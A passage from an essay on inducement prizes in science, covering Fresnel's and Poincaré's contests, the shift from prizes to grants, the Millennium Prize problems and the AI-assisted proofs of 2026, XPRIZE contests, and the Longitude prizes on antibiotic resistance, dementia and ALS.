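Fresnel was working on light well before the contest. He took up the wave theory in 1814 and did his first diffraction experiments in 1815, while suspended from his job by the government for opposing Napoleon's return. By July 1816 he had combined Huygens's idea with Young's, but could not yet add up the waves properly. He found a way to do this, the method of perpendicular parts, in January 1818 while working on polarization, the property of light that polarised sunglasses use. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Augustin Jean Fresnel* (2008) says the deadline made him set polarization aside and hurry to apply the method to diffraction. The contest probably brought the diffraction theory forward by months or a few years. It also put the theory in front of Poisson, who was hostile to it and skilled enough to find its strangest consequence.

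Poincaré had been working on his geometric approach to differential equations since the early 1880s. He told Mittag-Leffler that he had little hope of solving the problem completely, but wanted results good enough to enter. The contest gave him a subject and a deadline. Phragmén's questions then led him to an error, and correcting it led him to the tangle, so the promise of careful publication mattered at least as much as the money. Another editor might have found the same error in an ordinary submission, but correcting it might have been less urgent if a king had not already honoured the result.

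Of the three, Germain is the strongest case of a prize causing the research. Her earlier research was in number theory, and she began working on elasticity after the academy announced the prize. The academy extended the contest repeatedly, which kept her working on the problem for most of seven years and brought her criticism from mathematicians she had few other ways to reach. But Poisson, Claude-Louis Navier and others were soon working on elasticity too, so someone else would probably have found the equation for plates before long if she had not.

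All three could afford to compete because Fresnel had an engineer's salary, Germain had family money and Poincaré was a professor. Fresnel's superiors also gave him leave in the autumn of 1817, which may have been worth more to him than the prize.

### Why academies turned to grants

During the nineteenth century academies began paying for work in advance. In 1820 Baron de Montyon left the Paris Academy money for two large annual prizes, one for making an industrial process less unhealthy and one for improving medicine or surgery. The Academy got royal permission to depart from the will and spent the money on its journal, on awards for past work and on grants, which it still called prizes to avoid legal challenges. The grants, known as "encouragements", began in 1831, and Azoulay and Li (2022) describe them in *Scientific Grant Funding* as the earliest recorded grant system. They were smaller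 than the traditional prizes, so the Academy could help more people, including promising researchers without a reputation.

In a 1989 paper, the historians Maurice Crosland and Antonio Gálvez argued that this change was an improvement, because the cost of equipment had kept people out of prize contests and grants made the system more open. Equipment was certainly becoming more expensive. In his first experiments, Fresnel focused sunlight with a drop of honey and used apparatus made by a locksmith, which would have been inadequate in a laboratory of the 1890s. But the argument applies much less to mathematics and theory.

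Hanson disputes that grants replaced prizes because they worked better. He argues that grants gave the leaders of scientific societies more freedom, because they no longer had to judge anonymous entries on an announced question and could pay the same people repeatedly. The founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science proposed prize contests in 1831, but its leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to ten insiders. Hanson also points out that the Paris Academy often kept its awards secret. Azoulay and Li, citing Crosland and Gálvez, report that the informal system apparently avoided corruption. Britain's Royal Society spread its government grants more widely. From 1849 it made 2,316 grants to 938 scientists over 64 years, mostly to its own members in and around London, and it reformed its selection process after accusations of bias.

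Hanson tested this explanation on a survey of 135 eighteenth-century scientific societies. He counted prizes and medals as paying for results, and salaries, pensions and expeditions as paying for effort.

| Patrons | Effort only | Both | Results only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National or provincial government only | 4 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Such a government and others | 1 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Others only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
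| None recorded | 0 | 0 | 7 | 55 |

All 20 societies that paid for effort had a national or provincial government, counting kings, among their patrons. Hanson then used a statistical model to estimate how a purely scientific society would pay if its only patron were a national or provincial government not ruled by one person, which is roughly the situation of public research today. If such a society paid for either results or effort, the estimated chance that it paid only for effort was 83 percent. With a private patron instead, the chance was about 5 percent. Hanson concludes that grants may have spread because the patrons who prefer them became more common.

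The evidence for this is thin. Only five societies paid for effort alone, and only nine had a government patron without a single ruler. The estimated effect of that kind of patron could easily be due to chance. The model also omits societies' budgets, and governments may have been the only patrons rich enough to pay salaries. Hanson acknowledges that governments might have chosen grants because grants really are better. Still, the data weaken the claim that prizes have already been tested against grants and found inferior.

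Kalil doubted that prizes suit basic research because the funder often cannot specify the result in advance, and Azoulay and Li prefer grants for the same reason. This objection is weaker against the academies' contests, where the jury only had to describe a topic and could decide what counted as progress after reading the entries.

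## The Millennium Prize problems: proofs, money and understanding

A mathematical proof suits a target rule better than almost anything else a sponsor could ask for, because experts can check whether it is correct. On 24 May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, announced seven unsolved problems in Paris and promised $1 million for each. The table describes the problems in plain words and gives their status in early December 2026, based mostly on MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

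| Problem | What it asks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can shrink to a point, is the space a three-dimensional sphere? | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–03 and refused the prize in 2010 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do the primes stay as close as possible to their expected frequency? | Levent Alpöge and an AI model proved it in November 2026; no prize yet |
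| Navier–Stokes | Does a smooth flow of fluid always stay smooth? | OpenAI proved in September 2026 that it need not; no prize yet |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Does the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force make mathematical sense, and does its lightest particle have a mass above zero? | OpenAI proved the first half in October 2026; the second is open |
| P versus NP | If a computer can check an answer quickly, can it also find one quickly? | Open |
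| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Can a certain function reveal how many independent fractional solutions a cubic equation has? | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of shapes defined by equations always come from simpler shapes inside them? | Open |

### Publication, waiting and acceptance

The Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept solutions sent directly to it. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board adopted in 2018, a solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in an outlet that the institute approves on looser conditions. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". The institute decides whether the solution has won that acceptance, and may consider articles, conferences and awards devoted to the work. If it then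 wants a detailed examination, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field.

The prize therefore combines a target rule, which is the statement to be proved, with the institute's judgment of whether a proof has been generally accepted. The delay guards against errors like the one in Poincaré's winning memoir.

The institute is stricter than King Oscar's judges in that it accepts only a complete solution, so a memoir like Poincaré's would earn nothing. But if a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier, the institute can mention that person in the citation or include them in the award.

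### Wolfskehl's prize for Fermat's Last Theorem

Paul Wolfskehl, a German doctor who had turned to mathematics, left 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he died in 1906. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen announced the contest in 1908, with a closing date in 2007. It too required publication and a two-year wait.

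In the first year 621 attempts arrived, mostly from amateurs. Edmund Landau, a professor at Göttingen, had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave the manuscripts to students to check. The money clearly attracted entrants, but hardly any who could win. An amateur who badly overrates the chance of success loses little by trying, while the sponsor has to find the mistake. The Clay Institute avoids this work by leaving the first check to journals.

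Andrew Wiles, who eventually won, had come across the problem in a library book when he was ten. He began serious work in 1986, after Ken Ribet connected it to a central question in number theory. Suppose that *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ for some prime *p* of at least 5. Gerhard Frey had suggested studying the curve

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ).

Ribet proved that this curve could not be modular, which roughly means that it could not match any of a family of highly symmetric functions. But a conjecture from the 1950s held that every elliptic curve, the type Frey's belongs to, is modular. If Wiles could prove enough of the conjecture to cover Frey's curve, he would show that neither the curve nor *a*, *b* and *c* could exist.

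Wiles worked on this for seven years, mostly in secret, on a professor's salary at Princeton. In 1993 he announced a proof, but a referee's questions exposed a gap. He and his former student Richard Taylor closed the gap in 1994 with a new method for showing that curves are modular. The method easily passes the test for conceptual progress. Other number theorists extended it to prove the full conjecture in 2001, and later the Sato–Tate conjecture, a statistical law about elliptic curves.

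The Wolfskehl Prize had little to do with Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Inflation had destroyed most of the money Wolfskehl left, and Wiles received about $50,000 in 1997. He had wanted to prove the theorem since childhood, and Ribet's work had given him a route through mathematics that would be respectable even if he failed to prove the theorem.

### Perelman and Hamilton's Ricci flow

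Poincaré posed his conjecture in 1904. In its two-dimensional version, any loop drawn on the surface of a ball can shrink to a point, but a loop around the hole of a doughnut cannot. Mathematicians could not prove the three-dimensional version with the usual methods of topology, the study of properties of shapes that stretching does not change.

In 1982 Richard Hamilton proposed letting a space change shape gradually until anyone could recognise it. His Ricci flow follows the equation

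∂*g*/∂*t* = −2 Ric(*g*),

where *g* records the distances in the space and Ric(*g*) is a measure of its curvature. The flow tends to even out curvature, much as heat spreads through metal. A round three-dimensional sphere of radius *r* simply shrinks, with *r*² falling by 4 for each unit of time, so a sphere of radius 2 vanishes at time 1. Less regular spaces can form a thin neck that pinches off before the rest has become round. Hamilton planned to stop the flow, cut the neck, cap the ends and carry on. He could not exclude every awkward shape that might form, or show that the cuts would not pile up endlessly.

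Perelman, a mathematician in St Petersburg, overcame these obstacles in three papers posted online between November 2002 and July 2003. He found a quantity, which he called entropy, that never decreases during the flow, and used it to exclude the worst shapes. He then showed that the remaining trouble spots have a few standard forms, and that only finitely many cuts occur in any finite period. A space of the kind Poincaré described eventually vanishes. Reversing the cuts shows that the original space consisted of spheres joined at necks, which together make a sphere.

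The three papers run to about 70 pages, and Perelman never submitted them to a journal. By 2006 three teams had written out the argument in full. Geometers then applied the methods to other problems. Richard Bamler and Bruce Kleiner, for example, settled a long-standing conjecture about the symmetries of three-dimensional spaces by using a flow that continues through the pinching.

Perelman declined a Fields Medal in 2006. In 2010, more than seven years after his first paper, the Clay Institute awarded him the $1 million, and he refused that too, saying that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. Under the current rules, the institute could have divided the prize between them. Hamilton started the programme 18 years before the prize existed, and Perelman took it up in the 1990s, so the money almost certainly did not cause this proof.

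### Whether the million dollars mattered

*Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis, although the prize had been on offer for 26 years. This is because a mathematician who puts the chance of success at one in 10,000 should value the $1 million prize at $100, and a decade of failed work can end a career. Alessandro Maria Masullo was one exception. He has a separate 940-page manuscript on the problem, which he considers far from ready, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

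The list has probably had more influence than the money. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* reports that mathematicians often lend prestige to their work by counting the steps between it and one of the seven problems. Smithsonian magazine quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, calling such questions "lighthouses" that attract effort. But all seven problems were well known to specialists before 2000, and the Riemann hypothesis was on David Hilbert's famous list of 1900, which carried no reward.

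The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, lists the prizes' purposes as showing the public that mathematics has an open frontier, stressing the value of work on the deepest problems, and recognising historic achievements. These aims do not depend on the money changing anyone's plans. By that account, the scheme is much like a recognition prize, except that the sponsor names the achievements beforehand.

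The $1 million prize is a trivial sum for AI companies. According to TVP World, OpenAI does not intend to seek the prize for Navier–Stokes. The fame of the problems may still have influenced which ones the companies chose, and the prize is part of that fame. The cases so far are not enough to separate the effect of the prize from that of the fame.

### The AI proofs of 2026

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. The equations describe how fluids move, and the company's model constructed a flow in which they break down after a finite time, even though the flow starts smooth and a smooth outside force drives it. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the effort had begun only a week earlier. Mathematicians had laid the groundwork over many years, and Quanta Magazine traces a series of results,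 including work from 2013 and 2019, on similar breakdowns in the simpler Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction.

On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from a standard estimate. For *x* above 2,657, the difference is less than

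√*x* ln(*x*)/(8π).

There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, for example, and the estimate must be within about 1.1 million of the true count. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

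The proof arrived as 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel cannot tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one people care about, so the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks:

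1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

The communities certified the result within a day. One independent checker verified the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, as Sutherland recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

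On 26 October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that its equations define a consistent mathematical object. A group led by the physicist David Gross examined the Lean proof and reported that the construction meets the Wightman axioms, a standard list of conditions for a quantum field theory. The mass gap, meaning a minimum energy for creating any particle, was still unproved in late November. The official problem requires proof of both existence and the mass gap, so the existence proof alone does not qualify for the prize.

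### Who would be paid

The institute has neither promised to pay for AI proofs nor ruled it out. Under its rules, almost any "person" is eligible, however they found the proof. In its December statement, the institute acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal checking was much less developed, but held that their principles remain valid. These concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It now looks forward to a "rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann proof. Alpöge has posted code and a short announcement, so unless the institute relaxes its conditions, the two-year waiting period will start only when a refereed account appears.

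Credit may be harder to settle than correctness. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had unpublished work on a problem close to Navier–Stokes, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued directions derived from it. OpenAI denied this but later credited both men with concurrent work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The article notes that no formal check can establish where an idea came from. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind its proof. Under the institute's rules, it can share a prize, or award none if it cannot settle the attribution.

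### Correct proofs that nobody can explain

Days after the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Alpöge had released no readable paper. He first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, then called that figure a joke and put the length at 60,000 (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Even the lower figure is nearly 900 times the length of Perelman's papers.

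A theorem is useful even when its proof is opaque. Hundreds of published results begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Yates points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and all of them now hold without the "if". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede therefore go too far when they argue, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not qualify as a proof because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. But the earlier results use only the statement of the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, and none of the ideas in the proof. Conceptual progress depends on whether people can use those ideas elsewhere.

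A contest in October measured part of this gap. First Proof, a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems for which mathematicians had unpublished proofs of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. About 30 referees then gave the anonymous answers separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The two strongest entrants were GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several models repeatedly and checks their work.

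| | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, October | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct answers, previous round | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Adequate citations, October | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cost, October | $1,888 | $36 |
| Cost, previous round | $3,200 | $117 |

First Proof (2026) also reports that a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. The one system built on a model that anyone can download made major errors in every answer, at a cost of about $2,000. Ten problems are a small sample, and the problems change each round, so some of the improvement may be luck. Still, a sponsor paying for correctness alone would have paid ProofCouncil nine times, including for some answers that the referees found badly written.

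Conferences have begun to ask for evidence that authors understand their papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each submission to its 2027 meeting. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) attributes the requirement to AI, which has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. There were 1,665 submissions by November, about twice the number in each of the previous two years. A video is easy to require, but a well-rehearsed author could probably explain a paper's outline without understanding its hardest step.

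### Whether understanding follows

Defenders of these proofs can reply that understanding often comes later. Perelman's papers were too terse for most geometers, and his methods spread after other people wrote them out. Mathematicians have started the same work on the Riemann proof. On 1 December, eleven days after its release, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge expects most of the 60,000 pages to turn out to be unnecessary.

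How much mathematicians will learn depends on what the proof contains. In March, Tao thought a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. This is weak evidence, because Zador is not a mathematician and relied on automatic analysis of the text and code. An unfamiliar combination of known ideas could also be very valuable, as Fresnel's was.

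A further objection is that answers are useful only with understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack it cannot work out which questions they need to ask. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, argues that when proofs were scarce, solving a famous problem was a good sign that someone had deepened understanding of the subject, but that AI can now produce solutions without doing so. If Tao is right, prizes for proofs used to produce understanding largely because people could not reach the proofs without it.

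Better writing by AI may help, but only up to a point. Tao warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that an exposition can be too slick, making the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining a result and finding its "right proof". The Clay Institute's rules go a small way towards this by delaying payment until other mathematicians accept the work, but they guarantee nothing to the people who explain it. A sponsor could offer a separate prize for the best explanation of the Riemann proof, but a jury would have to judge the entries because no kernel could check them.

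## XPRIZE and the modern Longitude Prizes

Most of today's large inducement prizes reward a working device, which an organiser can test by using it. The best-known organiser is the X Prize Foundation, now called XPRIZE, an American non-profit that Peter Diamandis founded in 1994. In 1996 it copied Orteig's idea and promised $10 million for a private flight to space. Experts could check the result using radar data and flight dates.

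### SpaceShipOne and the Ansari XPRIZE

To win the Ansari X Prize, a team had to build a craft with private money, carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres, return them safely, and repeat the flight in the same craft within two weeks. The organisers later allowed a single pilot to fly with ballast in place of the two passengers, as Darling records in *Ansari X prize*. A craft with three seats would give the winner something to sell, and a quick second flight would show that the craft was cheap to reuse.

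The altitude kept the problem manageable. Lifting one kilogram to 100 kilometres takes about 1 megajoule. Putting it into a low orbit takes more than 30 megajoules, most of which goes into speed, and the craft must shed that energy as heat on the way down. A craft that only goes up and comes back doesn't need an elaborate heat shield.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Funding the X-Prize* (2007), a second-hand account, the sponsors paid a premium to an insurance company, which agreed to pay the $10 million prize if somebody won, so they did not have to set that money aside. The insurer consulted experts at Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, who thought a win was practically impossible, so the premium was low. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is the chance of a win times the payout, or $1 million for a 10 percent chance and $5 million for a 50 percent chance.

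Scaled Composites, aircraft designer Burt Rutan's company, won with flights on 29 September and 4 October 2004. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for the work. It cost about $30 million, three times the prize, according to Kay (2011), *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*.

Much of the technology in SpaceShipOne, the winning craft, was familiar. In 1963, a NASA pilot had twice flown the X-15 rocket plane above 100 kilometres within five weeks, after a bomber released it in the air. SpaceShipOne also dropped from a carrier plane. Its engine burned a solid fuel, rubber, with a separate oxidiser, nitrous oxide, and engineers had experimented with engines of this type since the 1930s. The main novelty was the wing. Near the top of the flight, the pilot tilted its rear half and the tail upward, so the craft fell belly first and steadied itself like a shuttlecock. It slowed in thin, high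 air, which limited the heating, and the pilot then lowered the wing and glided to a runway.

This was engineering progress with one striking invention, the tilting wing. Virgin Galactic signed a $250 million contract with Scaled Composites for a fleet of passenger craft whose design also had a tilting wing. But these successors came from the same company, so they are weak evidence that the idea spread beyond the contest.

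Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered. Only three made any kind of test flight, and only the winner attempted the prize. The foundation put the teams' total spending at more than $100 million, and *X PRIZE Foundation* (Hoyt and Phills, 2007) repeats that figure. In Scientific American's *Winner Takes All*, a spokesman put the total at a little over $60 million. The winner spent $30 million, so the other 25 teams spent an average of between $1.2 million and $2.8 million each. Either total is hard to reconcile with Corchón's standard model, in which rivals together never spend more than the prize.

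### Why teams spent more than they could win

Luciano Kay, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, looked for an explanation in questionnaires, documents and interviews with entrants and prize managers. For *Technological Innovation and Prize Incentives*, he also visited teams at work. He found that entrants wanted knowledge, credibility and future business as well as the prize money. The Ansari organisers had counted on this when they chose a sum big enough to interest newcomers but too small to attract the large aerospace companies.

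The same pattern appeared in a NASA contest for rockets that could take off and land vertically, as if on the Moon. Twelve small teams spent an estimated $20 million competing for $2 million in prizes. One winner, Masten Space Systems, spent about $2.5 million and received $1.15 million. NASA later paid the two winning companies $475,000 for test flights.

For *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied the Progressive Insurance Automotive XPRIZE while it was running, observing events, interviewing teams and organisers, and surveying entrants repeatedly. The contest offered $10 million for cars that could go into production and travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. *Using prizes to spur innovation* (MIT News, 2012) reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, mostly with money from members, friends and family. The teams included start-ups,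 racing enthusiasts, universities and high schools. Three teams each spent more than they could have won.

Entrants told the researchers that they wanted publicity, new markets and fun, and many said winning was not an important motive. People who expect to lose may play down their wish to win, so the surveys probably understate how much the money mattered. The surveys also left out people who wanted to enter but could not afford to. Still, the teams' spending supports their answers, since few could have justified their costs by the prize money alone.

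An organiser who cannot predict the solution may want several teams working on the same problem because they will try more approaches, though economic theory usually treats duplicated effort as waste. Theory also tends to favour prizes that put the winning invention in the public domain, whereas Kay found that sponsors generally let entrants keep their rights so that the entrants could start businesses.

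A third difference is that organisers may have to change the rules during a contest, whereas models typically assume that a sponsor announces a rule and later pays whoever meets it. The car contest began with one class and one race, but the organisers had to split it into two divisions and add two races. The prize managers Kay interviewed strongly advised against changing rules after the announcement, but Murray considers such changes almost inevitable. Burstein and Murray (2014), in *Governing Innovation Prizes*, therefore describe a prize as a way of organising work towards a goal while people still lack important information about it.

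Running the contest also costs money. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars with $3.5 million in prizes and a budget of $24 million, half of it seed funding for selected teams. DARPA had run two earlier races, so it could measure progress. No vehicle finished the desert course in 2004, but six completed a harder urban course in 2007. Kay cautions that it is hard to say how much of the improvement the prizes caused, because the races were only a small share of DARPA's research on such vehicles.

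### Targets that were too hard or already within reach

In 2007 XPRIZE and Google offered $20 million, from a fund of $30 million, to the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. The organisers extended the original 2012 deadline several times. In January 2018 they announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch by the final deadline in March, and the main prize expired.

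The teams could not raise enough money in time to reach the target, although it was within known engineering. The Soviet Union had landed a rover on the Moon in 1970. SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, launched a lander in 2019 at a cost of about $100 million, five times the first prize, and it crashed. Kay reports that some experts suggest a purse of a quarter to a third of the expected research costs, which would have been $25 million to $33 million here. SpaceIL would still have had to raise most of the money elsewhere, at a time when few customers wanted to send anything to the Moon. Intuitive Machines, which had not entered the competition, made the first private soft landing in 2024, with NASA paying it to carry instruments.

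The Archon Genomics XPRIZE failed for the opposite reason. In 2006 the foundation offered $10 million to the first team to read the full DNA of 100 people in ten days for no more than $10,000 each. It later changed the limits to 30 days and $1,000 each, with at most one error per million DNA letters. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $10 million in late 2006 and less than $6,000 by 2013. Companies were competing for a market worth far more than the prize, and the institute had been giving grants to develop cheaper methods. Only two teams had registered when XPRIZE cancelled the contest in August 2013. Diamandis said it was cancelled because innovation had outpaced it.

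That explanation holds better for price than for accuracy. The accuracy standard, one error per million letters, allowed about 3,000 errors in a genome of three billion, and no company had shown that it could meet this standard with nearly complete coverage at the required price. The foundation could have dropped the cost target and paid for accuracy, which the market was improving more slowly. Researchers did not publish a truly complete human genome until 2022.

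Forecasts of difficulty were wrong in both directions. The insurer's experts thought the Ansari target was nearly impossible, but a team reached it in eight years. The Google Lunar organisers first allowed five years for a landing that took private companies more than sixteen years.

### Carbon removal and the trouble with measuring

In April 2025, XPRIZE announced the result of its largest completed contest. The Musk Foundation had put up $100 million in 2021 for ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air or sea. Finalists had to remove at least 1,000 tonnes in a year, store the carbon durably, and show how they could reach a billion tonnes a year at an acceptable cost. More than 1,300 teams entered. Mati Carbon won $50 million for spreading crushed basalt on small farms, mainly in India. NetZero, Vaulted Deep and UNDO shared $28 million as runners-up.

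Rainwater absorbs carbon dioxide and becomes slightly acidic. The acid reacts with the basalt and turns the carbon into bicarbonate, which eventually washes into the sea and can stay there for thousands of years. Scientists had proposed speeding up this natural process decades earlier, so Mati's achievement was mainly to make it work on farms and to measure it.

The carbon removed is hard to measure because the bicarbonate drains away through soil and rivers. Teams have to combine samples with models, and the result depends on assumptions in a way that a spacecraft's altitude does not. The judges also had to assess forecasts of how teams would reach a billion tonnes, which they could not measure. Companies were also buying carbon removal during the contest, so the prize was not the only source of demand.

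### The Longitude Prize on antibiotic resistance

In 2014 the British innovation foundation Nesta revived the Longitude name for a new prize to mark the 300th anniversary of the original Act. The public chose antibiotic resistance as the prize's subject from a list of six problems. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics before they know whether bacteria are causing an illness, and unnecessary use helps resistant bacteria spread.

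The Longitude Prize's *Prize Rules* (2014) offered £8 million for a test usable beside the patient, anywhere in the world, that would show whether antibiotics were needed or which ones would work. The checklist set a numerical limit only for speed, requiring the result to be reported less than 30 minutes after the sample was taken. The test also had to be accurate enough for users to act on it and affordable in its intended markets, and a committee made the final decision. The contest therefore combined a fixed target for speed with a judged prize for most other qualities.

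The physicist David Deutsch objected that the rules described one kind of solution instead of the problem. He said it was as if the 1714 prize had accepted only astronomical methods, which would have excluded clocks. He wanted the organisers to reward any effective way of preventing the disaster. But a ship's longitude error can be measured at the end of a voyage, whereas it could take decades to find out whether one invention had slowed resistance worldwide. The organisers narrowed the target to something they could test, which excluded new drugs and every other approach.

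Nobody had won by the original deadline at the end of 2019. In April 2022 the organisers announced that they would accept tests that took up to an hour if no team met the 30-minute limit by September. The Longitude Prize's *60-minute diagnostic tests tackling antibiotic resistance* (2022) explains that experts thought a one-hour test would still help doctors choose a drug, since laboratory results usually took two to three days.

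The Swedish company Sysmex Astrego won in June 2024 with a test for urinary tract infections. A cartridge the size of a smartphone draws less than half a millilitre of urine into tiny channels, some of which contain antibiotics, and an analyser monitors how the bacteria respond to each drug. The test detects an infection in 15 minutes and identifies a suitable antibiotic within 45, which would have been too slow under the original time limit.

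The technology came from basic research by Johan Elf's group at Uppsala University, which had been developing ways to measure individual bacteria with no medical product in mind. Elf says in Challenge Works' *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024) that hearing about the prize made the group see a use for the method, and that the criteria then guided the design. As a winner, he has reason to be generous to the sponsor, but the dates fit his account, since the team entered in 2015 and founded Astrego in 2017. Uppsala University's *Innovation in rapid bacterial diagnostics wins international prize* (2024) notes that the Japanese company Sysmex bought Astrego and took over development in 2022, before the prize money arrived. The contest seems to have turned an existing scientific method into a product.

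### Dementia and ALS

Nesta's later Longitude Prizes pay much more of their money before anyone wins.

| Prize | Planned payments before the final award | Final award | Final award's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance, 2014–2024 | Up to £2 million | £8 million | At least 80% |
| Dementia, 2022–2026 | £3.42 million | £1 million | 23% |
| ALS, 2025–2031 | £6.5 million | £1 million | 13% |

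The dementia prize was for technology that helps people in the early stages of dementia live independently. The organisers chose 24 teams from 175 applicants and gave them £80,000 each, then gave five finalists £300,000 each, according to Alzheimer's Society's *Longitude Prize on Dementia*. In March 2026 the judges chose CrossSense, an AI assistant that runs on existing smart glasses and helps the wearer recognise people and objects. De Poli, Knapp and colleagues evaluated the five finalists independently for the judges (*Innovation by Design*, 2026). They are still studying whether people will use the devices confidently at home and whether the contest stimulated innovation in the field.

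The ALS prize comes closer to paying for scientific knowledge. ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Entrants use AI to look for drug targets, molecules that a medicine could act on to slow the disease. Longitude Prize (2026) announced in May that 20 of nearly 100 teams would receive £100,000 each and access to data including the genomes of 9,000 patients. The first stage runs until the end of December 2026. Ten teams will receive £200,000 each in 2027 for laboratory work, and five will receive £500,000 each in 2028 to validate their best targets.

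The final £1 million will go in early 2031 to the target with the strongest evidence of therapeutic potential. A drug based on that target would still have to pass trials in patients, so the judges will have to judge how convincing the biological explanation is before anyone knows whether it leads to a treatment.

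## What statistical studies find about prizes, medals and grants

The Orteig Prize, the Longitude Prize and the Ansari X Prize are famous because somebody won them. Few people remember the prizes that expired unclaimed, so a list of well-known cases makes prizes look more effective than they are. Khan warns in *Inventing Prizes* that the usual stories, including that of the Longitude Prize, may mislead for a similar reason.

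Statisticians call this selection bias, meaning that the cases studied differ systematically from those left out. It can also arise when sponsors pick subjects where progress already looks likely, or when inventors decide whether to enter. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes that Britain's Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors whose work was commercially valuable typically patented it and ignored the prizes. The Society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so its winners probably included many people whose inventions would not have sold.

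To estimate what a prize adds, researchers need a comparison group that is similar in every important way except for the prize. A few studies come reasonably close to having one.

### Farm machinery and medals

From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual shows where inventors competed with ploughs, reapers, steam engines and dairy equipment. The Society usually published its list of prizes a year ahead, and engineers tested the machines, sometimes on working farms. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that tied cut corn into sheaves, but the judges found none good enough. They awarded the medal the next year to an improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

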